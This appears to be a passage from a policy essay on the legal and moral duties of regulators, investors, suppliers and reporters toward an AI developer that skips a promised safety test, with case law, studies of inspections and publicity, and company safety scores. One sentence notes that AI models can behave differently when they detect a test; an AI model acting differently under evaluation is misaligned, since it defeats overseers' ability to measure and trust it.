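The leading federal case on an agency's refusal to enforce the law is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it had never approved for executions. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges should normally presume they cannot review such a refusal. The Court reasoned that an agency has to weigh whether anyone broke the law, whether it would win and whether its staff could do more good elsewhere, and that it usually knows more about these matters than a judge does. The presumption does not apply when a statute contains guidelines for choosing cases. The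 Court left open whether it applies when an agency has in effect abandoned its responsibilities.

*Heckler* interprets a federal statute and does not bind state courts, but they make a similar distinction. Courts in California and New York can order an official to carry out a clear duty, but will not usually tell an official how to use discretion. A New York court could order the new office to publish its yearly report, but it would be very unlikely to order the attorney general to sue.

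Even a law that says officials "shall" act may not give people a constitutional right to make them act. In 1999 Jessica Gonzales's estranged husband took their three daughters in breach of a restraining order. Colorado law provided that police "shall" use every reasonable means to enforce such orders. Gonzales repeatedly asked the Castle Rock police for help over several hours, but they did not look for him, and he killed the girls. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the Supreme Court held 7–2 that she had no constitutional right to have the order enforced, partly because police have traditionally kept some discretion even under laws that seem to require an arrest. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights found in 2011 that the United States had violated her rights and her daughters', but it could not force the country to pay compensation.

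Victims who want compensation from a regulator face another obstacle. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for negligence, except over "discretionary functions". Courts ask whether the official had a choice, and whether that kind of choice involves public policy. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine alleged that the government had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that its own rules required. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead, because an official has no discretion to ignore a fixed requirement. No federal rule requires anyone to check Firm A's tests before it uses a model, so a regulator who didn't check them would not be ignoring a fixed requirement. California protects regulators even more, because its Government Code shields public bodies from liability for "failing to enforce any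 law".

These rules make practical sense because if any resident could force a lawsuit, the most determined residents would set the office's priorities. The lawyer might spend the year on a late test at Firm A while a worse breach elsewhere went unexamined. The drawback is that a resident who thinks the office is neglecting its job has to complain to voters or legislators. Voters elect the attorney general in both California and New York.

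### Duties to protect people in Europe and international law

Courts applying European human rights law start from the state's duty to protect people, then decide how much choice officials have about the means. Lawyers call such duties positive obligations because they require a government to act, not just to avoid doing harm.

European human rights law requires states to regulate and supervise dangerous industries. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul in April 1993, which buried nearby homes and killed 39 people, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas almost two years earlier. The court found that Turkey had violated the right to life, both by failing to prevent the deaths and by failing to hold officials properly to account. A Turkish court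 had given two mayors suspended fines worth about €10 each. Although a public body ran the tip, the European court wrote that the duty to protect life covers any activity, "whether public or not", and especially dangerous industries.

*KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024) extended this approach to a diffuse harm. An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women argued that heatwaves endangered them and that their government was doing too little about climate change. The court ruled by 16 votes to one that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life. The country had missed an earlier target for cutting emissions and had not worked out how much more it could emit. The court gave Switzerland wide discretion over which measures to take, but little over whether to have an adequate plan. It refused to hear four women who had applied as individuals, because they had not shown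 that climate change affected them severely enough. The association was allowed to bring the case, which suggests that people endangered by untested AI models would do better to form an association before suing.

In its climate opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice concluded unanimously that states owe one another a duty to take due care to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. A state can break international law by failing to pass the rules needed to limit emissions by companies under its jurisdiction. In that case the breach is the state's failure to regulate, and the companies' emissions do not become its own acts. The opinion is advisory, but governments and courts give such opinions great weight.

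None of these rulings concerned AI. The reasoning in *Öneryıldız* extends fairly easily to frontier AI development if a government has expert warnings that an activity could kill many people and lets it continue without effective supervision. The climate opinion is harder to extend because it rests on treaties and customary rules about the environment. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the same court had held more generally that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. That might cover a government that knows a company's AI agents are attacking foreign hospitals, but it would be hard to extend to a company's forgetting to run a safety test.

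The European duties also leave out the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises frontier developers under the AI Act. All 27 EU countries have joined the European Convention on Human Rights, but the EU itself has not, so nobody can take the AI Office directly to the European Court of Human Rights for failing to supervise a developer. A citizen could bring a case against a member state, but the state would answer that it had handed this job to the Commission. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, has not joined the Convention either.

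### Investors and the duty to use leverage

Investors have a more detailed standard than regulators do, but it is not law. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply to every business, including pension funds, chip suppliers and newspapers. They cover potential as well as actual harm. Principle 13 distinguishes businesses that cause a harm, contribute to it or are directly linked to it, and Principle 19 and its commentary explain what each should do.

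1. A business that causes a harm, or may cause one, should stop or prevent it.
2. A business that contributes to someone else's harm should end its contribution, and use its leverage to reduce whatever harm remains.
3. A business that has not contributed may still have a direct link to the harm, because a company it deals with is causing it. If it has leverage over that company, it should use it.
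4. If it lacks leverage, it should look for ways to get more, for instance by offering incentives or working with others.
5. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm that leaving might do.
6. If it stays because it cannot do without the relationship, it should be able to show that it is still trying, and should accept the damage to its reputation or finances that staying may bring.

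Firm A would cause the harm if its untested model attacked a hospital. The pension fund had no part in skipping the test, so it is probably only directly linked to the harm. With 0.1% of the votes, it has little leverage, so it should look for allies. Twenty funds of the same size would together hold 2%. Selling is a later step, because the buyer might care less about testing.

The chip supplier has far more leverage and should use it even if its only connection to the harm is a direct link. The UN's human rights office has also advised that a business linked to a harm can become a contributor to it if it knows about the harm for a long time and does nothing. After the reporter's story, the supplier and the fund could no longer claim they didn't know.

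The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses the same steps in its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. Companies are free to ignore the guidelines, but governments that adopt them must set up a National Contact Point to hear complaints. In 2012 campaigners from India, South Korea, the Netherlands and Norway complained that a steelworks the South Korean company POSCO planned to build in the Indian state of Odisha would drive thousands of people from their homes and land. They complained about POSCO and two of its investors, including the manager of Norway's oil fund, Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), which held about 0.9% of the shares.

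NBIM argued that the guidelines did not apply to minority shareholders. The Norwegian contact point rejected this in May 2013. It found that NBIM had breached the guidelines by refusing to cooperate with the complaint and by having no strategy, except on child labour, for responding to human rights risks it learned of at companies it owned shares in. A month earlier, the UN's human rights office had advised that the Guiding Principles also covered minority shareholdings. The Dutch pension fund ABP, which faced the same complaint, accepted that the guidelines applied and agreed to use its influence with POSCO.

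Under the decision, even a small shareholder has some responsibility. NBIM needed a way of noticing serious risks and acting on them, but it did not have to sell its shares or succeed in changing POSCO's plans. The OECD guidelines let a fund with thousands of holdings start with the worst risks. A fund with a policy on child labour but none on dangerous AI would have much the same fault that the contact point found in NBIM. But the contact point could not fine NBIM or order it to do anything, so its decision worked only by embarrassing the fund.

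### What fiduciary duty allows

By contrast, courts enforce the fund manager's duty to savers. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which governs most private pension plans in the United States, requires managers to act prudently and "solely in the interest" of the plan's members. State laws place similar duties on the managers of public pension funds.

Courts have ruled against using retirement funds for purposes other than providing retirement income. In the English case *Cowan v. Scargill* (1984), trustees from the mineworkers' union refused to approve an investment plan unless the fund avoided foreign investments and industries that competed with coal. The judge ruled against them because a pension fund exists to pay pensions, and many of its members had retired and no longer depended on the coal industry. In January 2025, a federal judge in Texas found that American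 Airlines had breached its duty of loyalty to employees by letting BlackRock, which managed part of their retirement savings, pursue environmental and social aims when voting shares. The judge later awarded no damages because the employees had not proved a loss.

But a manager who presses Firm A to run its test can often give a financial reason. Skipping tests may lead to penalties, lawsuits and lost customers, which lower the value of the shares. The fund also owns parts of other companies that an attack could hurt. If an attack would cost those companies $10 billion and the fund holds 0.1% of each, the fund would lose $10 million. A test that cuts the chance of an attack by 1 in 2,000 would then be worth $5,000 to the fund on average, while the fund's share of the test's cost would be $300. That gain easily justifies a letter to the board but might not justify a year of meetings.

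The US Department of Labor has treated voting a pension fund's shares as part of the manager's fiduciary duty since 1988. The manager therefore can't ignore a shareholder vote at an AI developer just because AI is controversial. The manager must vote in the savers' interest, which may mean supporting a proposal on testing or opposing one that would cost too much.

The harder case is a step that would reduce the danger to the public but lower the fund's returns. In Britain, the Law Commission, an official body that reviews the law, concluded in 2014 that trustees may act on non-financial concerns if they have good reason to think members share them and doing so does not risk significant financial loss. Hart and Zingales would approve of the first condition. American law is generally stricter, and a 2023 Florida law requires managers of public pension money to consider only financial factors.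 A manager in Florida could still raise the missed test as a financial risk, but could not sell at a loss to make a moral point.

### Reporters as watchdogs

American journalists have set themselves a duty close to one of pressing developers on safety. The Society of Professional Journalists' 2014 code of ethics describes a "special obligation to serve as watchdogs over public affairs and government". Under the code, journalists should also be vigilant and courageous in holding powerful people accountable. A frontier developer is a private company, but its safety is a public affair when state laws govern it.

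The code has no legal force and, according to its text, could not have any under the First Amendment. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised. If a state cannot make a newspaper print a reply, it surely cannot make one investigate Firm A. A newspaper may dismiss a reporter who breaks its own rules, but that is a matter between the reporter and the employer.

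The European Court of Human Rights also calls the press a "public watchdog". In a 1991 case about the British newspapers *The Observer* and *The Guardian*, it said that the press has the task of passing on information of public interest and that the public has a right to receive it. The doctrine limits what governments can do to reporters, but it gives nobody a right to sue a newspaper that missed a story, because only states can violate the Convention. The court has extended similar protection to campaign groups and researchers, so an academic who measures how well Firm A keeps its promises might benefit too.

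The protection matters most to someone in the reporter's position. William Goodwin was a trainee reporter at *The Engineer* in 1989 when a source told him that the software company Tetra was in financial trouble. The information seemed to come from a confidential plan that had gone missing. British courts ordered Goodwin to name the source and fined him £5,000 when he refused. In *Goodwin v. the United Kingdom* (1996), the European court ruled for Goodwin, reasoning that sources would stop talking to the press if reporters could not protect them. The court expects reporters who claim this protection to act in good faith and give accurate information.

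Reporters do have some enforceable duties once they start work on a story. They can be sued for defaming a company and, in the United States, for breaking a promise to a source. Two Minnesota newspapers named Dan Cohen, a political adviser, after their reporters had promised him confidentiality, and he lost his job. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect the papers from his claim. A reporter who promised confidentiality to the person who leaked Firm A's memo could therefore be sued for naming that person, but not for ignoring the memo.

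### What the law's silence shows

The law requires least of subscribers, who may complain to the enforcement lawyer or cancel but don't have to do either. Businesses that build products on a developer's model have a better route in the EU, where the European Commission says they can report the developer's breaches through a dedicated channel. In the table, a soft duty is one that a code or an international standard sets out but no court enforces.

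| Outsider | Binding duty | Soft duty | Bare permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general of California and New York | None to sue over a particular breach | To choose cases fairly and for good reasons | Investigate, sue, settle |
| New York's new AI office | Review developers' incident reports; publish a list and a yearly report | None specific to AI | Review the public's reports; write rules; fine unregistered developers |
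| EU AI Office | Follow fair procedure; none to open a particular case | To try talks first, by its own policy | Demand documents, evaluate models, require changes; propose fines |
| European governments | Protect life through rules and supervision | To follow the climate opinion's standard of care | Choose the means |
| Pension fund manager | Be loyal to savers and prudent, including when voting | To use and build leverage over companies the fund is linked to | Question the board; sell if savers do not suffer |
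| Chip supplier or lender | None to press | To use and build leverage | Set conditions; refuse to deal |
| Reporter | Avoid defamation; keep promises to sources | To act as a watchdog | Investigate, publish |
| Subscriber | None | None | Complain, cancel, publicise |

Many of the gaps in outsiders' legal duties have good explanations that leave the moral question open. A government that could order reporters to investigate could also steer them away from its own mistakes, so legislators do not impose that duty. Courts leave enforcement to the attorney general because judges are badly placed to run that office. These are reasons against letting the state or a judge enforce a duty, and someone can accept them and still think the reporter ought to publish.

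The law on rescue is a starker example of the gap between legal and moral duty. In most American states, a stranger who walks past Singer's drowning child commits no crime. Vermont is an exception, and its maximum fine is $100. Hardly anyone concludes from these laws that walking past is acceptable or only slightly wrong.

When the law imposes no duty because legislators debated one and rejected it, their reasons may also count against a moral duty. New York's legislators expressly ruled out private lawsuits under the RAISE Act. If they did so because many weak claims would distract developers from safety work, that is also a reason for a subscriber not to organise many weak complaints. If they did so because the companies lobbied hard, their decision is no evidence of what subscribers owe. Probably nobody has considered whether chip suppliers owe a duty over skipped tests, so on that question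 there is no judgement to defer to.

Discretion also leaves moral questions open. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin pointed out in 1967 that the word has more than one sense. A baseball umpire deciding whether the runner or the ball reached second base first has discretion in the sense that nobody can overrule the call, though it can still be wrong. Someone told to pick any five soldiers for a patrol has discretion in a stronger sense, because no standard governs the choice. The enforcement lawyer's discretion is like the umpire's. No court will make her sue Firm A, but if she ignores the missed test because the company's chief executive is a friend, she has misused her power.

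## What studies of other industries show

The enforcement lawyer may sue Firm A over its missed test, and the reporter may publish the memo. Both have a stronger reason to act if such steps usually change what companies do. Nobody has run an experiment in which some AI developers face inspectors or reporters and others don't, but economists have studied close equivalents at factories, building sites and food companies.

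The main difficulty in measuring the effect of outside pressure is that outsiders choose their targets. Regulators tend to inspect dangerous factories, so inspected factories may have more accidents than the rest even if inspections prevent accidents. A good study therefore compares companies that were pressed with similar companies that were not, preferably where chance decided which were pressed.

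### Inspectors

California's workplace-safety regulator randomly picks some employers in high-injury industries to inspect. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have chosen but didn't. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced sales, jobs or credit ratings.

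The three researchers did not have the list from which the regulator drew firms, so they built a comparison group by matching firms by industry and region. The US Department of Labor, in a review under the same title, therefore rated the causal evidence only "moderate". The same researchers later studied a federal programme that allocated some inspections at random. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), they estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a fall of about 9%.

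More inspections don't always help much. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the inspection rate for one group of plants, on condition that it assigned the extra visits at random. Those plants complied only slightly better. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year and those it expected to pollute most up to ten times a year. In the researchers' simulations, visits the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

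The threefold figure comes from a model of how plants and inspectors behave, so it is less certain than the experimental result. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues (2014) give a plausible reason for the figure. They estimated that the average inspection in the group with random visits cost plants about half as much as the average ordinary inspection, because random visits were less likely to find an extreme polluter.

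A regulator with five frontier developers to watch can visit all of them, so it would have to choose which models and tests to inspect. The enforcement lawyer's discretion is valuable if she has a tip like the reporter's memo. Without one, she could look through hundreds of test records at Firm A and miss the gap.

### Auditors whom the company pays

Inspectors often rely on reports from private auditors, and in most industries the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 industrial plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the two largest cities in Gujarat. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

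- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a flat fee from a central fund.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid accurate auditors more.

Under the usual system, 29% of the audit readings that the engineers checked were false reports of compliance. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, which suggests that some auditors never took all the samples. The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring auditors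 who were more honest.

The plants in the reformed group also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance.

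The way the regulator penalized plants probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or ordered a power cut in more than 70% of cases where a plant's pollution was at least ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 50% over. The worst polluters therefore had the most to fear from an honest report, and they made nearly all the improvement. The researchers estimate the benefit at about $7,300 per plant and the cost at $1,300, but call these figures tentative.

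The researchers in Gujarat tested the four changes only as a package and for only two years, so they could not tell how much each change contributed, or whether the engineers who checked the auditors would eventually have become corrupt too. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. An evaluator whom Firm A picks and pays has the same reason to please the client as Gujarat's auditors had, even if both are honest.

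### Publicity

In May 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace-safety regulator, adopted a common rule to issue a press release naming any employer whose penalties from an inspection exceeded a cutoff. The cutoff was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. OSHA did not make the rule public. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but the local paper is more likely to hear about the $41,000 penalty.

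*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff to study how other employers reacted. When OSHA issued a press release, later inspections of workplaces in the same industry within 5 km found 1.7 fewer violations each, a drop of 73%. The effect shrank with distance. In Johnson's appendix, the effect across all workplaces within 50 km is 0.66 fewer violations, about 30% of the average.

Johnson also estimated that OSHA would have to carry out 210 extra inspections to reduce violations as much as one press release does. He gave his assumptions in an interview for Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020). In the three years after a release, OSHA makes about 311 inspections of workplaces in the same industry within 50 km, and these find 30% fewer violations. An inspection reduces violations at the same workplace's next inspection by 48%. Using these rounded figures, one release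 is worth about 194 inspections (311 × 30 ÷ 48), which is close to the published estimate.

The result depends heavily on how many neighbours one counts. Johnson's 2017 draft estimated that a press release was worth "at least 40" inspections, because it counted only the 20 or so that took place within 5 km.

The estimates are also imprecise. Exceeding the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points, so Johnson scaled up the difference he observed about fourfold. The true effect within 5 km could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations. Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that "too many variables" affect safety for anyone to credit a press release with an improvement, and he doubted that the effect would last. Comparing penalties on either side of the cutoff largely addresses the problem of other variables, because another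 cause would have to change abruptly at the same penalty. Johnson also estimated fewer violations throughout the following three years, although the figure for each period is uncertain.

Employers seem to have feared their workers' reaction more than OSHA's, since violations fell where unions were strong but hardly changed where they were weak. Customers can react too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy gives the example of a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after a press release about its safety violations.

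*The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) supports part of this explanation. Heese and Leonelli examined 554 OSHA press releases between 2003 and 2023, comparing counties where a release appeared with counties in the same state where the penalty fell below the cutoff for a release. Workers at nearby workplaces in the same industry sent OSHA about 15% more tips, or roughly 400 extra in all. The increase appeared where unions were strong and where news outlets covered the release, and it faded after about six months.

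The extra tips led to more inspections, and OSHA found 21% more violations. This is consistent with Johnson, who counted violations *per inspection*. Employers can become more careful while OSHA catches more of those who don't, and both papers report fewer injuries. But the extra tips faded much sooner than the improvement in employers' compliance that Johnson found, so they cannot explain all of that improvement.

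Newspaper closures provide a test of what happens when press scrutiny falls. In *When the local newspaper leaves town*, Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022) studied 33 closures of American daily papers, according to a summary by Good Jobs First, which supplied the data on violations. They followed 10,647 facilities of listed companies and compared those that lost a local paper with those that didn't, including other facilities of the same company. In the three years after a closure, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2% at the facilities that lost a paper.

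Towns that lose a newspaper are often in decline, and that decline might itself lead companies to cut corners. To address this, Heese and colleagues used the spread of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising away from newspapers for reasons unrelated to factory safety. Closures that followed its arrival also led to more misconduct. The effect was strongest in counties with only one paper and at companies the press had covered most.

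Regulators' records include only detected violations. If reporters also help regulators find violations, some of the misconduct that a newspaper's closure encourages goes unrecorded, and the true rise is larger than 1.1%. But other research on the press has had mixed results. Heese and colleagues cite a 2008 study by John Core and others, which found that companies did not change executives' pay after critical coverage. They also cite work by Gurun and Butler showing that local papers write too favourably about local firms that advertise with them.

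### Who finds out

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales identified who brought to light 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Among the cases that someone other than the company's management revealed, employees accounted for 17%, the media for 13% and industry regulators, such as those for energy or medicines, for another 13%. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the stock market, accounted for 7%, and shareholders for 3%.

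This count of cases has no comparison group, so it can't show how many frauds would have stayed hidden without reporters. It also leaves out undetected frauds. In later work, the same three economists estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light.

In health care, where employees who report fraud against the government can often collect part of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in the data, compared with 14% in other industries. The enforcement lawyer and the fund manager are therefore unlikely to discover a missed test themselves. They depend on people like the one who leaked the memo, and they can make such leaks more likely by protecting or rewarding those who come forward.

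### Shareholders

In November 2014 New York City's pension funds asked 75 companies to let large, long-term shareholders nominate directors. They picked 33 of these companies because they were in carbon-intensive businesses such as coal, oil and electricity. Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma followed the companies' plants in *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (2021). The plants then released fewer toxic chemicals and less greenhouse gas than similar plants owned by companies the funds had not approached, and the air within a mile of them became cleaner.

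The companies had spent more on pollution control, and the researchers found no sign that they had cut pollution merely by producing less. But the funds chose which companies to target and may have picked some that were about to improve anyway. American plants also report their own toxic releases. Besides cleaner air, the funds had asked for the right to nominate directors, which would have let shareholders threaten the people in charge. A holder of 0.1% of Firm A can't make that threat with a polite letter.

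In *Active Ownership* (2015), Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li analysed 2,152 private attempts by one large investor to change environmental, social or governance practices at 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. The investor succeeded 18% of the time. Share prices rose about 7% more than expected in the year after a successful attempt began, while unsuccessful attempts had no effect on share prices. On environmental and social questions, the investor succeeded more often when it worked with others.

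The investor itself recorded which talks succeeded, and some companies would have made the change without being asked, so the talks probably caused change less than 18% of the time. It is also unclear whether the talks raised share prices, since well-run companies may be both more willing to agree and more likely to do well.

Davidson Heath and colleagues reached a contrary result in *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?* (2023). They found that socially responsible funds buy shares in companies that already pollute less and treat workers better, but that the companies do not improve significantly when these funds invest more. The funds also made little use of shareholder proposals. A fund manager who owns Firm A's shares and never raises the missed test should expect about as little improvement.

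### Boycotts and animal-welfare pledges

In June 2011 Israeli consumers used Facebook to organise a boycott of cottage cheese, a staple food whose price had risen steeply since the government lifted price controls in 2006. Igal Hendel, Saul Lach and Yossi Spiegel studied the boycott in *Consumers' Activism* (2017). Prices fell at once and were still low more than three years later. The researchers estimated that demand at the start of the boycott would have been as much as 30% higher without it.

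Prices also fell further than the loss of customers could explain. The researchers think the manufacturers feared new price controls, lawsuits or more boycotts. If so, the boycott worked partly by making state action more likely, much as the subscriber's complaint might lead the lawyer to sue Firm A. The case was unusually favourable, though, because everyone who joined stood to gain cheaper cheese. The researchers also had no similar country without a boycott for comparison, so the 30% depends on a statistical model of what people would otherwise have bought.

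A boycott over principles can backfire. In July 2020 the head of Goya Foods, an American food company, praised President Trump. Trump's critics called for a boycott of Goya, and his supporters urged people to buy more. Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu found in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (2023) that Goya's sales rose by 22%, mainly because of new customers in strongly Republican counties, and returned to normal within three weeks. If AI safety became a partisan issue, a campaign to cancel subscriptions to one developer's products might bring it new subscribers from the opposing party.

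Campaigners for farm animals have had more lasting success by asking food companies for specific promises. They typically ask a company to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a set date, and threaten protests and bad publicity if it refuses. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of groups that run these campaigns, has reported in recent years that companies have fulfilled about nine in ten of the cage-free pledges that have come due.

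This rate probably overstates the campaigns' success. The coalition counts its own successes, relying largely on what companies report, and its total doesn't yet include pledges with later deadlines. In the United States, about 40% of laying hens were cage-free in 2024, well short of the number needed to meet every pledge. Several states have also banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, so some companies would have had to change anyway.

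Pledges on chickens raised for meat have done worse. Many companies promised to switch by 2026 to slower-growing breeds, which cost more to raise because they eat for longer and take up more space. KFC dropped this promise in Britain in 2024. A company is likely to give in when it expects a campaign to cost it more than meeting the request, and to break its promise if keeping it turns out to be expensive.

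### From factories to frontier models

The workplaces and plants in the strongest studies shared several features that made pressure easier to apply and its effects easier to measure. The table separates two questions an outsider might ask about Firm A, because the studies provide more evidence on one than the other.

| Feature of the industries studied | Did Firm A run the tests it promised? | Is Firm A's model safe? |
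|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can count the harm | Yes, they can count skipped tests | Partly; they can count break-ins but not disasters that haven't happened |
| It happens often | Partly; each company releases a few models a year | No, for the worst harms |
| It is local | No, the public can't see inside | No, victims could be anywhere |
| The standard is written down | Yes, but Firm A wrote it and can change it | No, there is no agreed level of safety |
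| Inspectors understand the process | Mostly; records can show whether a test ran | Often not |

The most serious obstacle to measurement is that the worst harms are rare. Suppose Firm A's test halves a 1-in-1,000 chance of a deadly attack. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, a researcher would need about 47,000 models that had gone through the test and 47,000 that had not. If five companies each released ten models a year, collecting them would take almost 1,900 years. Studies of AI developers will therefore have to measure steps that should reduce the danger, such as running a test, whereas researchers in Gujarat could follow a reform from honest reports to cleaner water.

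Engineers testing a plant's water could repeat an auditor's reading with the same equipment and expect a similar result. A plant manager might turn on the filters for the day of the visit, but the water does not react to being measured. An AI model, however, can behave differently when it detects a test, and two competent evaluators may disagree about which test to use.

Publicity about one company can influence fewer others in the frontier AI industry. Johnson's figure of 210 inspections came from 311 inspections of other workplaces. If a story about Firm A improved compliance by 30% at each of four rivals, the same calculation would give 4 × 30 ÷ 48, or 2.5 inspections. But those four companies would be the rest of the frontier industry, so the story could still reduce a large part of the total risk. They also watch one another closely, which matters because Johnson found no effect on workplaces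 in other industries.

Union strength seems to have mattered a great deal in the OSHA studies, and few AI engineers belong to unions. But their skills are scarce and a rival would often be glad to hire them, so Firm A may have as much reason to worry about their reaction as a unionised factory has to worry about its workers' reaction, though nobody has tested this.

Penalties also differ. Gujarat's regulator could have a plant's electricity cut off, while California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.0002% of Firm A's $500 billion value. An honest report that led only to such a fine would give the company little reason to change. Bad publicity might do more, as it seems to have done among American employers. According to Duke, company lawyers told OSHA's former head that their clients worried more about a press release than about a fine.

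What a company would lose by giving in may matter most. A food company can work out what cage-free eggs will cost and recover much of it from customers. Asking Firm A to run a $300,000 test is similar, but a long delay could make it lose its lead over rivals, and its managers may believe the lead is worth almost any amount of bad publicity. Competition also makes the company more vulnerable, since a lawsuit or the loss of a big customer hurts more when rivals are close behind. It is hard to predict which effect is stronger.

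Evidence from other industries therefore most supports requests that are cheap to carry out, specific and easy to check. One example is "Test this model for cyberattack ability before any more staff use it." The reporter could find out within weeks whether Firm A had complied. If the fund manager only asks Firm A to take safety more seriously, the company can agree without changing anything.

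## What published measurements show about AI companies under scrutiny

Several groups of researchers now score AI companies against lists of what a company should do. They can't inspect the companies from the inside, so they rely on what the companies publish or agree to tell them, and sometimes on news reports.

### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies.

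They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording. The promise to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) became three indicators, on cybersecurity, insider threats and staff access. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

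The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared information with the government. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps them advertise.

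A company can score low without having broken its promise. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof, and a detailed account of how a company protects its model weights could help someone steal them. High scores can mislead too. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because companies that make neither got the points automatically.

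The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because nobody had scored the companies before they signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect the commitments already fit the first group's business better. They blame the White House for not creating a way to monitor compliance, and suggest that companies report what they have done six months after making such a promise.

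### What safety frameworks commit a company to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the promises in twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The low scores may still partly reflect a hard test, since aviation has had decades to develop its standards. In the first version of the study, published in December 2025, the top score was 35% and the score for copying every best practice was 52%, so a difference of a point or two means little.

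Many frameworks lost points for vagueness. Companies wrote that they "may consider" pausing development, or would act "as appropriate", and often did not say who would decide. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Vague wording also protects a company under SB 53, because a commitment only to consider an action is hard to violate. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

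Firm A would score rather well on this measure because its testing promise is specific, and it would get the same credit whether or not staff ran the test. An outsider relying on the score would think better of Firm A than of a company that promised less and did everything it promised.

### Two indexes over time

Two other groups publish new editions of their scores. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. In the scores below, an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

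| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
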